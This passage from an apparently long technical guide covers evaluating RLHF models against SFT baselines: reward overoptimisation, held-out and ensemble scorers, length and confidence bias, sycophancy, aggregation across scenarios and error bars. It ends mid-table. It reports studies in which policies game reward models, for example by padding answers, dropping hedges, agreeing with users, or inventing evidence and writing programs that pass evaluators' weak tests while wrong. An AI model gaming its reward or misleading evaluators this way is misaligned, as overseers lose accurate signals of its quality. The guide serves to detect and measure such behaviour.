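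$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log M\}}.$$

Two separate limits produce this. One is the familiar bound of $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations for a policy within $K$ nats. The other limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and only some share $p$ of those would suit any given prompt. The comparisons tell the policy nothing about the remaining answers, so it can at best pick the top one of about $2pM$ candidates. The best of $N$ normally distributed rewards lies at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, on average. Together, in units of one standard deviation,

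$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons and a suitable proxy can reach this bound up to a constant factor, with or without noise in the labels. If one answer in a thousand suits a prompt, 300,000 comparisons support about 6.4 nats of optimisation, and doubling the comparisons adds only 0.7 nats. Optimising further increases divergence in pursuit of differences the data cannot resolve.

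The proof assumes that the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from one normal distribution, and that the comparisons were chosen without knowledge of those rewards. But real answers resemble one another, and a reward model can learn from one answer about others, which the independence assumption excludes. The gold scores that the team plotted for four prompts were also skewed, not normally distributed. The argument therefore relies heavily on the empirical test.

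For that test they used a public 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The comparisons came from 1,000 prompts sent to an online chat arena, with 300 pairs of answers for each prompt. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers and applied best-of-n or an exact reweighting of the samples. They then recorded the highest average gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation.

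A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted these peaks closely, explaining between 94.7% and 99.2% of the variation across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method. Lines in $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted far worse. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 11%, and the evidence for this flattening is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve. For the smallest proxies, $\log M$ without the square root fitted about as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. Each line also has two free parameters and is fitted to only ten points, so many slowly rising curves would fit well.

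The study is a limited guide to comparing RLHF with SFT. It only selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model, without reinforcement learning or human raters. Its theory gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't derive the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. Its figures in nats also don't transfer directly to PPO, since Gao and colleagues found that PPO used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation.

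The peaks are also somewhat flattering. The team located each one using the gold reward, which a developer in practice doesn't have.

### Scoring with something other than the training reward model

Developers can check for overoptimisation by scoring answers with a held-out reward model or a judge that never saw the preference data, or by collecting new human ratings. An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, is mainly a way to prevent overoptimisation during training.

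| Remedy | What it helps with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out reward model | Errors peculiar to the training reward model | Errors that both models learned from similar data |
| Ensemble used in training | Answers that only some members overrate | Answers that all members overrate |
| Judge not trained on the same preferences | Errors learned from the preference data | The judge's own biases |
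| Fresh human ratings | Errors of the automatic scorers | Raters' own mistakes |

A new scorer is needed even when the prompts are new. Wahi points out that testing on new prompts with the same biased scorer can expose memorised cases but miss a flaw in the scorer.

In the noise example, a held-out reward model is less useful if it shares some of the training reward model's error. If the error variance still equals the variance of the gold reward, but half of it comes from error common to both models, best-of-16 still raises the training score by 2.5 points and the gold reward by 1.25. The held-out score rises by 1.87, because it also includes the shared error. This is less than the rise in the training score, but still 50% more than the real gain.

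Eisenstein and colleagues measured something close to this. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. From each copy they made five reward models by fine-tuning on the same preferences with different seeds. The 25 reward models of a given size had almost identical accuracy on ordinary validation pairs. To test them under optimisation, the team had each one pick the best of 64 summaries and let the others score its choice. For the largest size, with 3 billion parameters, the average scores were:

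| Scorer | One draw | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that made the selection | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Others from the same pretrained copy | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Others from different pretrained copies | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when the scorer came from a different pretraining run. Only half as much disappeared when the scorer came from the same run. The remaining 1.68 points may still contain error, because every model in the table learned from the same human preferences. A scorer from a different pretraining run is therefore more independent than one that differs only in its fine-tuning, but neither is fully independent.

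Training reward models on separate preference data doesn't guarantee that they're independent either. *SuperHF*'s two reward models were trained this way and still gave similar scores. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier Anthropic experiment with the same kind of split. RLHF raised both scores, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap may understate the problem.

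A held-out reward model is also no longer held out once a developer uses it to choose checkpoints or training settings. Those choices then favour answers that the model scores too highly. This effect is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, but a final comparison should use a scorer that played no part in those choices.

### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

Reward models with similar accuracy often disagree on heavily selected answers, so averaging several of them should make training safer. An answer that exploits one model's error will usually score lower with the others. Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarisation policies against single reward models and against ensembles of five. The table shows the average score from their larger evaluation model at three strengths of the KL penalty. The "base" reward models have 220 million parameters and the "large" ones have 770 million.

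| Reward used in training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Mean of five base models, pretrained separately | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| One large model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Mean of five large models, pretrained separately | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

With a single base model, weakening the penalty made the summaries much worse, as scored by the larger model. The ensemble of base models reduced this decline by at least half but didn't prevent it. The single large model also did slightly worse at the weakest penalty, while the ensemble of large models kept improving. Ensembles whose members shared one pretrained copy helped less.

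Averaging the ensemble's scores did not help when all five members made the same mistake and scored the same flawed answers highly. Lists made up about 8% of answers in the preference data, but roughly half of the answers from a chat assistant trained for helpfulness. People had shown no preference for lists, which were equally common among the chosen and rejected answers in that data. In a task that rewarded factual consistency, the policy learned to write short summaries that left out numbers, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

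The team's explanation is that disagreement among reward models is a good sign of uncertainty near their training data but a poor one far from it. Optimisation moves the policy's answers into regions where none of the reward models has seen examples, and there the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. High agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good.

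The team also judged the policies with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on the preference data, and the results were less favourable. Ensembles still helped, but win rates fell as the policies moved further from the SFT model, in runs where the larger reward model had shown less sign of trouble. The team concludes that a scorer trained on the same preferences as the training reward model can overestimate performance. If they had reported only held-out reward, some overoptimised policies would have looked fine. However, a prompted judge has its own biases, and the study had no human raters to settle disagreements.

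### Do reward-model benchmarks predict what people prefer?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, typically its accuracy on answer pairs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used new human votes to test whether that score predicts the quality of a language model trained with the reward model. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 human preferences between chat models' answers with sets of answers that a program can mark as right or wrong.

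To validate it, they used nine reward models to tune nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one for each reward model. The original model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the answer it scored highest, as the preferred answer, with another of the 16 as the rejected one, and trained a copy on these pairs using DPO. The copies therefore differed only in the reward model used to tune them. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

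| Reward model used for tuning | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| *None (the starting model)* | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Four tuned models were clearly better than the starting model. Four others scored slightly below it, but the differences were well within the uncertainty, so training on those reward models' preferences probably had no effect that people could notice. One of these four was trained with the largest reward model, and a 7-billion-parameter model did better than the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family. Even the best model led by only 38 points, which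 on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 55% of votes.

The starting model had already been through its developer's preference training, so it had less room to improve than an SFT model would have. The experiment still gives a direct reason not to judge answer quality by reward scores, because all nine copies were trained on the answers their reward model scored highest.

Accuracy on the human preference pairs was the best single predictor of the Arena scores, and the benchmark's correlation with them reached 0.77. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole chat models, rather than individual answers, had almost no predictive value. Scores on RewardBench, the established benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the Arena scores. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because Frick and colleagues had picked popular reward models that already did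 well on it. Among models with similarly high scores, a benchmark can lose its predictive power even if it separates good reward models from bad ones.

The 0.77 correlation also calls for caution. With nine models, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures across many kinds of prompt against the same nine outcomes, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to chance. The preference pairs, the final votes and most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, which should make prediction easier than it would be for a product with different users. The team acknowledges that DPO on a fixed set of answers gives a policy less opportunity to exploit a reward model's errors than PPO does. Benchmark accuracy might therefore predict less well when optimisation is stronger.

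A reward model's score on its weakest kinds of prompt predicted the votes better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This fits the theory about systematic errors. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training, and an average over areas would hide that weakness.

Fresh votes are the most direct of these checks because they don't rely on a reward model. They are also slow and expensive to collect, which is why the experiment stopped at nine. They measure which answer people prefer when reading, and a long or persuasive answer can win a vote without being more correct.

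## Can reward rise through length, style or persuasion alone?

A rater who spends a minute comparing two answers can see immediately which is longer, tidier or more confident, but may need much longer to find a factual error. If these features sway even a small share of choices, the reward model learns to score them, and RLHF can raise the reward by training the language model to produce more of them.

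Optimisation can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 56% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the longer answer $\log(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24 points, higher. If the SFT model writes the long and short versions equally often, the optimal policy for the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the long one by $e^{0.24/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 11, so the tuned model writes the long version 92% of the time. Its average reward rises by 0.10, although its answers are no better.

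New raters with the same taste would confirm the gain by preferring the tuned model's answer in 52.5% of comparisons. A held-out reward model trained on similar people's choices would also show the gain.

Language-model judges can share the bias. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the benchmark's creators originally left length uncontrolled because the people in the data they analysed showed similar biases. Written instructions to the judge don't reliably remove such biases. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model labelled preferences under a constitution (a document of principles) that explicitly discourages flattery and undue agreement. The reward model fitted to those labels still gave such behaviour a positive weight.

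### Length bias now runs in both directions

Studies from around 2023 usually found that reward models and judges favoured long answers, but that is no longer a safe assumption. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An older reward model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct one when it was wordy. Several newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, and apparently overcorrected.

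Language-model judges also differ in their length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges favoured answers expanded with filler, while Claude slightly favoured the shorter version and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found very little length bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, but warns against generalising beyond its one rubric and one way of measuring length effects.

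If an RLHF model writes longer answers than its SFT baseline, the extra length may raise or lower its reward, depending on the scorer. An easy test is to pad a sample of the SFT model's answers without adding content and score them again.

### How much of the gain was length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known measurement for RLHF in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human choices between answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between chat replies (RLCD). Each baseline was the SFT model that PPO started from.

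The team sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the two models' average rewards within each band. Weighting the differences by the number of answers in each band gave the reward gain that remained at similar length. In a separate experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length,

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|,$$

which is highest when an answer hits a target length $L$. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, then compared each method's answers with the SFT model's.

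| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, SFT → PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Reward gain from PPO | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain left | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

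On WebGPT, almost none of PPO's reward gain remained among answers of similar length. That result is uncertain because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few length bands held many answers from both models. A run with a stronger KL penalty had more overlap. Its reward gain was much smaller, and 15.1% of it remained. On Stack, the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had less room to raise reward by writing longer answers.

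The length-only reward came within two points of ordinary PPO on all three sets, so the judges detected little benefit from the learned reward model beyond that of a length target. But training towards a length evidently changed the content of the answers too. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%, which suggests the judges weren't choosing on length alone. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to add description to reach the target. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%.

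The preference data were only mildly skewed toward longer answers, which were preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between reward and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The team traced this to how the reward models learn. The models couldn't confidently predict the preferred answer in most pairs, and in the easy pairs it was usually the longer one.

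Balancing the preference data for length can break the link between length and reward. When the team did this with the Stack pairs before training the reward model, the tuned policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model, and the judges preferred its answers to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation.

### A worked example with length bands

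Suppose an SFT model and an RLHF model answer the same prompts, and the tester sorts their answers into three bands:

| Length of answer | SFT: share of answers | SFT: average reward | RLHF: share of answers | RLHF: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 tokens | 60% | 0.0 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 100 to 200 tokens | 30% | 1.0 | 40% | 1.2 |
| Over 200 tokens | 10% | 2.0 | 50% | 2.0 |
| **All answers** | | **0.50** | | **1.50** |

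The RLHF model's raw reward advantage is 1.00 point. Within the three length bands, its advantage is 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which averages 0.14 when weighted by the two models' combined answers. The other 0.86 points come from the RLHF model writing more of its answers in the bands that score well. The weighted average is 0.18 if the tester uses the SFT model's distribution of lengths instead, and 0.10 with the RLHF model's.

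Length bands also bring back the problem that rewards have no common zero across prompts. Each band mixes answers to different prompts, so the constants that a reward model adds to individual prompts no longer cancel. If prompts that call for long answers happen to have high constants, the long bands will score well even if length itself doesn't affect the reward. Singhal and colleagues' band averages have this weakness, but their correlations among answers to the same prompt do not. Comparing the two models on each prompt, and using a regression to adjust for the difference in length, avoids this problem.

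### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues took the regression approach for AlpacaEval. They fit its judge's preferences with a logistic regression:

$$P(m\text{ beats }b\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the model under test and $b$ is the baseline. The difference $\theta_m-\theta_b$ measures how much better $m$ is than $b$ overall. The second term accounts for length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. Because tanh flattens out, the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The last term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all instructions with the length term set to zero.

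For example, if we ignore the instruction term, an RLHF model with a model term of 0.2 and a length coefficient $\phi$ of 0.8 has a predicted win rate of 55% when its answer is as long as the SFT model's. If its answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is $0.8\times0.76$, or 0.61, and the predicted win rate rises to 69%.

Controlling for length made the benchmark much harder to game. Telling the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its ordinary win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open RLHF-tuned models lost the most places on the leaderboard, which fits the idea that they had benefited from the judge's preference for longer answers.

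A regression can also be gamed. If someone cuts a model's bad answers to a few characters, the regression attributes their losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. This raised one score from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a small penalty on the size of $\phi$ reduced it to 12.2%. Averaging the win rates on longer and shorter answers, a simple form of length bands, was far more vulnerable to this manipulation.

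The same idea works for reward scores. For each prompt, subtract the SFT answer's reward from the RLHF answer's and fit

$$r(x,y_{\text{RLHF}})-r(x,y_{\text{SFT}})=\alpha+\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_{\text{RLHF}}-\ell_{\text{SFT}}}{s}\Big)+\text{error}.$$

The intercept $\alpha$ estimates the reward advantage at equal length. If the RLHF answer is much longer on nearly every prompt, $\alpha$ is an unreliable extrapolation.

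Dubois and colleagues note that testers can control for other features, such as the presence of lists, by adding them to the regression. A separate term for lists is worth adding because Eisenstein and colleagues' chat policy produced lists far more often than they appeared in its training data.

### When longer answers are better

Suppose an SFT model answers a question about a medicine with the dose alone, and the RLHF model adds the daily limit and the drugs to avoid. The second answer is longer because it includes more useful information, so adjusting for length removes some of the credit for the improvement. This objection to adjusting for length is stronger when the SFT model learned from very short examples, as InstructGPT's did.

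The evidence partly supports the objection. In *Judging the Judges*, every judge preferred a full answer to a cut-off version of it in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude and GPT-4o did this without favouring padded answers, so a judge can reward completeness without rewarding length itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also argues that some of the correlation between reward and length reflects real information, and cites work in which an uncorrected reward model's scores level off beyond roughly 100 tokens.

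The RLHF model's raw advantage includes any reward it gained from longer answers, even if the extra length was padding. Adjusting for length can also remove reward earned through useful detail, so it is better to report both figures than to treat the adjusted one as the true advantage. If they differ a lot, the tester can have people mark which sentences in a sample of the longer answers add correct and relevant information. The tester can also give both models a length limit that suits the product, so that both have to leave something out.

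### Confidence and persuasion

A confident tone can raise reward without adding length. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and found that all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer carried the hedge, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training a policy on such rewards encourages it to omit hedges whether or not its answers are correct.

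*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF could increase human approval without making answers more correct. The baseline was the SFT model from which PPO started. In one task, the model answered questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of around 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test.

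The team trained two policies for QuALITY, one with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments and the other with a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks evaluators wrote for themselves. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and they earned more for correct decisions.

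| | QuALITY, task reward model | QuALITY, general reward model | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, SFT → RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, SFT → RLHF | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in which questions the models could answer doesn't explain the rise. Evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes for both models on QuALITY and spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs. The RLHF model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs often passed every test that evaluators wrote.

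However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code and undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF caused this. During training on QuALITY, the policy received so little of each passage that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it, and the reward models received none of the passage. Training could therefore reward a plausible argument but had almost no way to reward a correct one.

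Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general reward model. They used a newer Llama model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, but they found that the programming setup also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

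According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. That fairly describes some rating work, but the limitation narrows what the result shows. The experiment shows that approval and correctness can diverge when neither the policy nor the reward model can check the facts, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in a well-built pipeline. The human measurements still matter for anyone planning a comparison, because the evaluators had the full passage. Most people take about a quarter of an hour to read 5,000 tokens, so the three-minute limit forced the evaluators to rely heavily on the argument.

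### Agreement with the user

The SFT baseline may already be sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with the user at the expense of truth. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open checkpoints from five model lineages in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. One form of sycophancy, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every later checkpoint, so it does not require preference training. A comparison that finds equal sycophancy in the SFT and RLHF models may only show that both have the problem.

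Preference training can still add to sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of chat answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, then predicted people's choices from these features. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

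The same team tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. A persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the error usually beat the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was demanding because the team had used a related reward model to select each endorsement from 4,096 samples, but had not selected the corrections this way.

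Two measured forms of sycophancy, giving biased feedback and repeating a user's mistake, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made repeating a user's mistake less common, as well as adopting a user's wrong answer. A reward model can favour agreement on some prompts and truth on others, so the net effect of optimisation depends on the prompts and the available answers.

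*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures this prompt by prompt. For each prompt containing a false belief, the team scored 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones with public reward models and calculated

$$\Delta(x)=\text{average reward for agreeing}-\text{average reward for correcting}.$$

The prompt's constant cancels, and a positive value means that the error raised the reward. The team found positive values on a substantial share of prompts across several reward models. A tester can run this check on the reward model before comparing any policies.

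Correcting one bias may leave the others in place or make them worse. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and confidence biases by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representation, but sycophancy resisted this kind of correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit only length or only sycophancy also increased the other. Sycophancy is therefore still worth measuring when a length penalty is used. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out that research on sycophancy doesn't test how people perceive the answers, so the measures need some care.

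### What to report beside the reward

Four further measurements help readers judge whether a reward gain reflects better answers:

- Length: give each model's average and spread in tokens, the share of answers that hit the limit, and the reward advantage both before and after adjustment.
- Formatting: count lists, headings and bold text in each model's answers, then strip the markup from both and score them again. Some markup is useful, as in a list of steps, so a smaller advantage after stripping isn't proof of a fault.
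- Factual accuracy: use questions with known answers, and ask each one both plainly and with a user's wrong suggestion attached. The drop in accuracy between the two versions measures sycophancy, and testers should report it for the SFT model as well.
- Careful human ratings: give raters the sources, enough time to read them and, for programs, a full set of tests. If this is too expensive for every prompt, use a random sample and have other raters judge the same answers quickly. Report how often each group accepts wrong answers from each model. If the RLHF model's advantage appears only in the quick ratings, its answers are probably more convincing rather than more correct.

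## What can an average over scenarios hide, and how certain is it?

Even if reward tracked answer quality perfectly, its average over several scenarios could mislead. Suppose a developer compares an SFT model with an RLHF model in five scenarios, and reward changes by the same amount on every prompt within a scenario. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives these win rates:

| Scenario | RLHF reward minus SFT reward | RLHF win rate |
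|---|---|---|
| Emails | −0.5 | 37.8% |
| Summaries | −0.5 | 37.8% |
| Translation | −0.5 | 37.8% |
| Advice | −0.5 | 37.8% |
| Debugging | +3.0 | 95.3% |
| **Average, equal weights** | **+0.2** | **49.3%** |

The RLHF model has the higher average reward, but the SFT model is better in four out of five scenarios, and people comparing the two models' answers would choose the SFT model's slightly more often.

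### Why mean reward and win rate disagree

A win rate limits how much one scenario can contribute to the average. In debugging, the RLHF model's win rate is 45.3 percentage points above an even chance, and the maximum is 50. In each of the four scenarios with small deficits, it is 12.2 points below an even chance, and together these deficits total 49 points, more than the gain in debugging. Mean reward has no such limit, so the gain of 3 in debugging outweighs the losses in the other four, which add up to 2.

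Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which ways of scoring a model follow from preference data alone. They require the score for a single pair of answers to rise with the probability that people prefer the model's answer, and an average over many pairs to weight each pair by how often it occurs. They prove that only a win rate meets both conditions, though one may first apply an increasing function to each preference probability. Leaving the probabilities unchanged gives the ordinary win rate, and taking their log-odds gives the difference in mean reward if the Bradley–Terry model holds.

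Log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 59% adds 0.36 points of reward, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 2.40. Mean reward therefore depends heavily on near-unanimous preferences, which are hard to measure. A few labels on similar pairs aren't enough for a reward model to distinguish 95% agreement from 99%, which is the difference between a lead of 3 points and a lead of 5.

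Compressing the reward scale can reverse which model has the higher average. Suppose the SFT model scores 1.0 in all five scenarios, and the RLHF model scores 0.5 in four and 4.0 in the fifth, debugging. If the developer caps all scores at 2.5 to stop extreme values from dominating, the gain in debugging shrinks from 3.0 to 1.5 and the mean change falls from +0.2 to −0.1, even though the same model is still better in each scenario. Reward also has no common zero across prompts, so a cap affects prompts whose rewards include a high constant more than others. It is safer to cap the difference between the two models on each prompt.

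Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes the predicted win rate but not the sign of the mean. If the five differences were half as large, the RLHF model's predicted win rate would be 51.4%, and if they were twice as large, it would be 41.5%. The accuracy of a win rate calculated from rewards therefore depends on how well the reward model is calibrated, a problem that counting actual votes avoids.

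### The weight of each scenario

If debugging has weight $w$ and the other scenarios share the rest, the mean change is $3w-0.5(1-w)$, which is positive only if $w$ is more than one seventh, or about 14%. The win rate passes 50% only if $w$ is more than about 21%. Equal weights put debugging at 20%, between the two thresholds, so the two measures disagree. The SFT model does better on both measures for a company whose customers spend 10% of their time on debugging, and the RLHF model does better on both for one whose customers spend 30%.

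Testers often set the weights without noticing. Averaging over prompts weights each scenario by its number of prompts, while averaging over scenarios weights them equally. Suppose the test has 225 prompts in each of the first four scenarios and 100 in debugging. The same scores then average −0.15 over prompts and +0.2 over scenarios.

Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on how the tester divides the scenarios. Splitting debugging into Python and JavaScript, with a gain of 3 in each, would raise the average over scenarios from 0.2 to 0.67. Weights based on expected use, as reflected in InstructGPT's customer prompts, are easier to defend, but usage differs between products and changes over time. If the tester states the weight at which the result changes sign, readers can apply their own weights.

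### Which summary for which decision?

| Summary | Value in the example | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | +0.2 | Choosing one model when a large gain in one scenario can make up for small losses elsewhere |
| Median scenario | −0.5 | Predicting what will happen in a typical scenario |
| Win rate | 49.3% | Predicting which model's answers users would choose more often |
| Worst scenario | −0.5 | Replacing a model without making any use much worse |
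| Full distribution | Four losses of 0.5 and a gain of 3 | Deciding what to fix, or whether to use different models for different scenarios |

The full distribution is the most useful report here because the developer couldn't tell from any of the single-number summaries that it is better to use the RLHF model only for debugging requests. If the developer can recognise those requests and send only them to the RLHF model, the average gain over the SFT model is 0.6, three times the gain from using the RLHF model everywhere.

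The result for the worst scenario needs the most caution, because testing many scenarios makes it likely that one will look bad by chance. If five scenarios had the same true change and each estimate had a standard error of 0.15, the lowest estimate would on average be 0.17 below the true change. Retesting the worst scenario on fresh prompts would show whether the loss is real.

### Paired differences

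Any of these summaries is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. For the mean, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference between the two models on each prompt,

$$d_i=r(x_i,y_i^{\text{RLHF}})-r(x_i,y_i^{\text{SFT}}),$$

and basing the error bar on how much these differences vary. If $s_d$ is their standard deviation, the standard error of the average over $n$ independent prompts is $s_d/\sqrt n$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average.

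Pairing helps because both models tend to score high on some prompts and low on others. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.5, then

$$s_d=\sqrt{1.5^2+1.5^2-2(0.5)(1.5)(1.5)}=1.5.$$

If the models answered separate random sets of prompts, the corresponding figure would be 2.12, and the test would need twice as many prompts per model for the same precision. Pairing should help reward scores more than most measures, because a reward model's arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. When a paper prints a separate error bar for each model's average, readers have to assume that the models' scores are uncorrelated, which usually overstates the uncertainty of the comparison.

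### How many prompts are enough?

A test needs enough prompts to have a good chance of detecting the smallest gain worth knowing about. That chance is the test's power. To detect a true gain $\delta$ with 80% power, while accepting a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, the number of independent prompts is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s_d^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With $s_d=1.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, this gives about 1,760 prompts. A uniform gain of 0.1 corresponds to a win rate of only 52.5%. A developer who cares only about larger gains needs far fewer prompts, about 70 to detect a gain of 0.5.

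Part of the variation in $d_i$ comes from the prompts and part from the randomness of sampled answers. Miller's version of the formula separates them by replacing $s_d^2$ with

$$\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{RLHF}}^2+\sigma_{\text{SFT}}^2}{K}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the models, each $\sigma^2$ is one model's average variance between answers to the same prompt, and $K$ is the number of answers sampled from each model per prompt. If all three variances are 0.75, they add up to 2.25 when $K=1$, which matches the standard deviation of 1.5. The table shows how the design changes the number of prompts needed to detect a gain of 0.1:

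| Design | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
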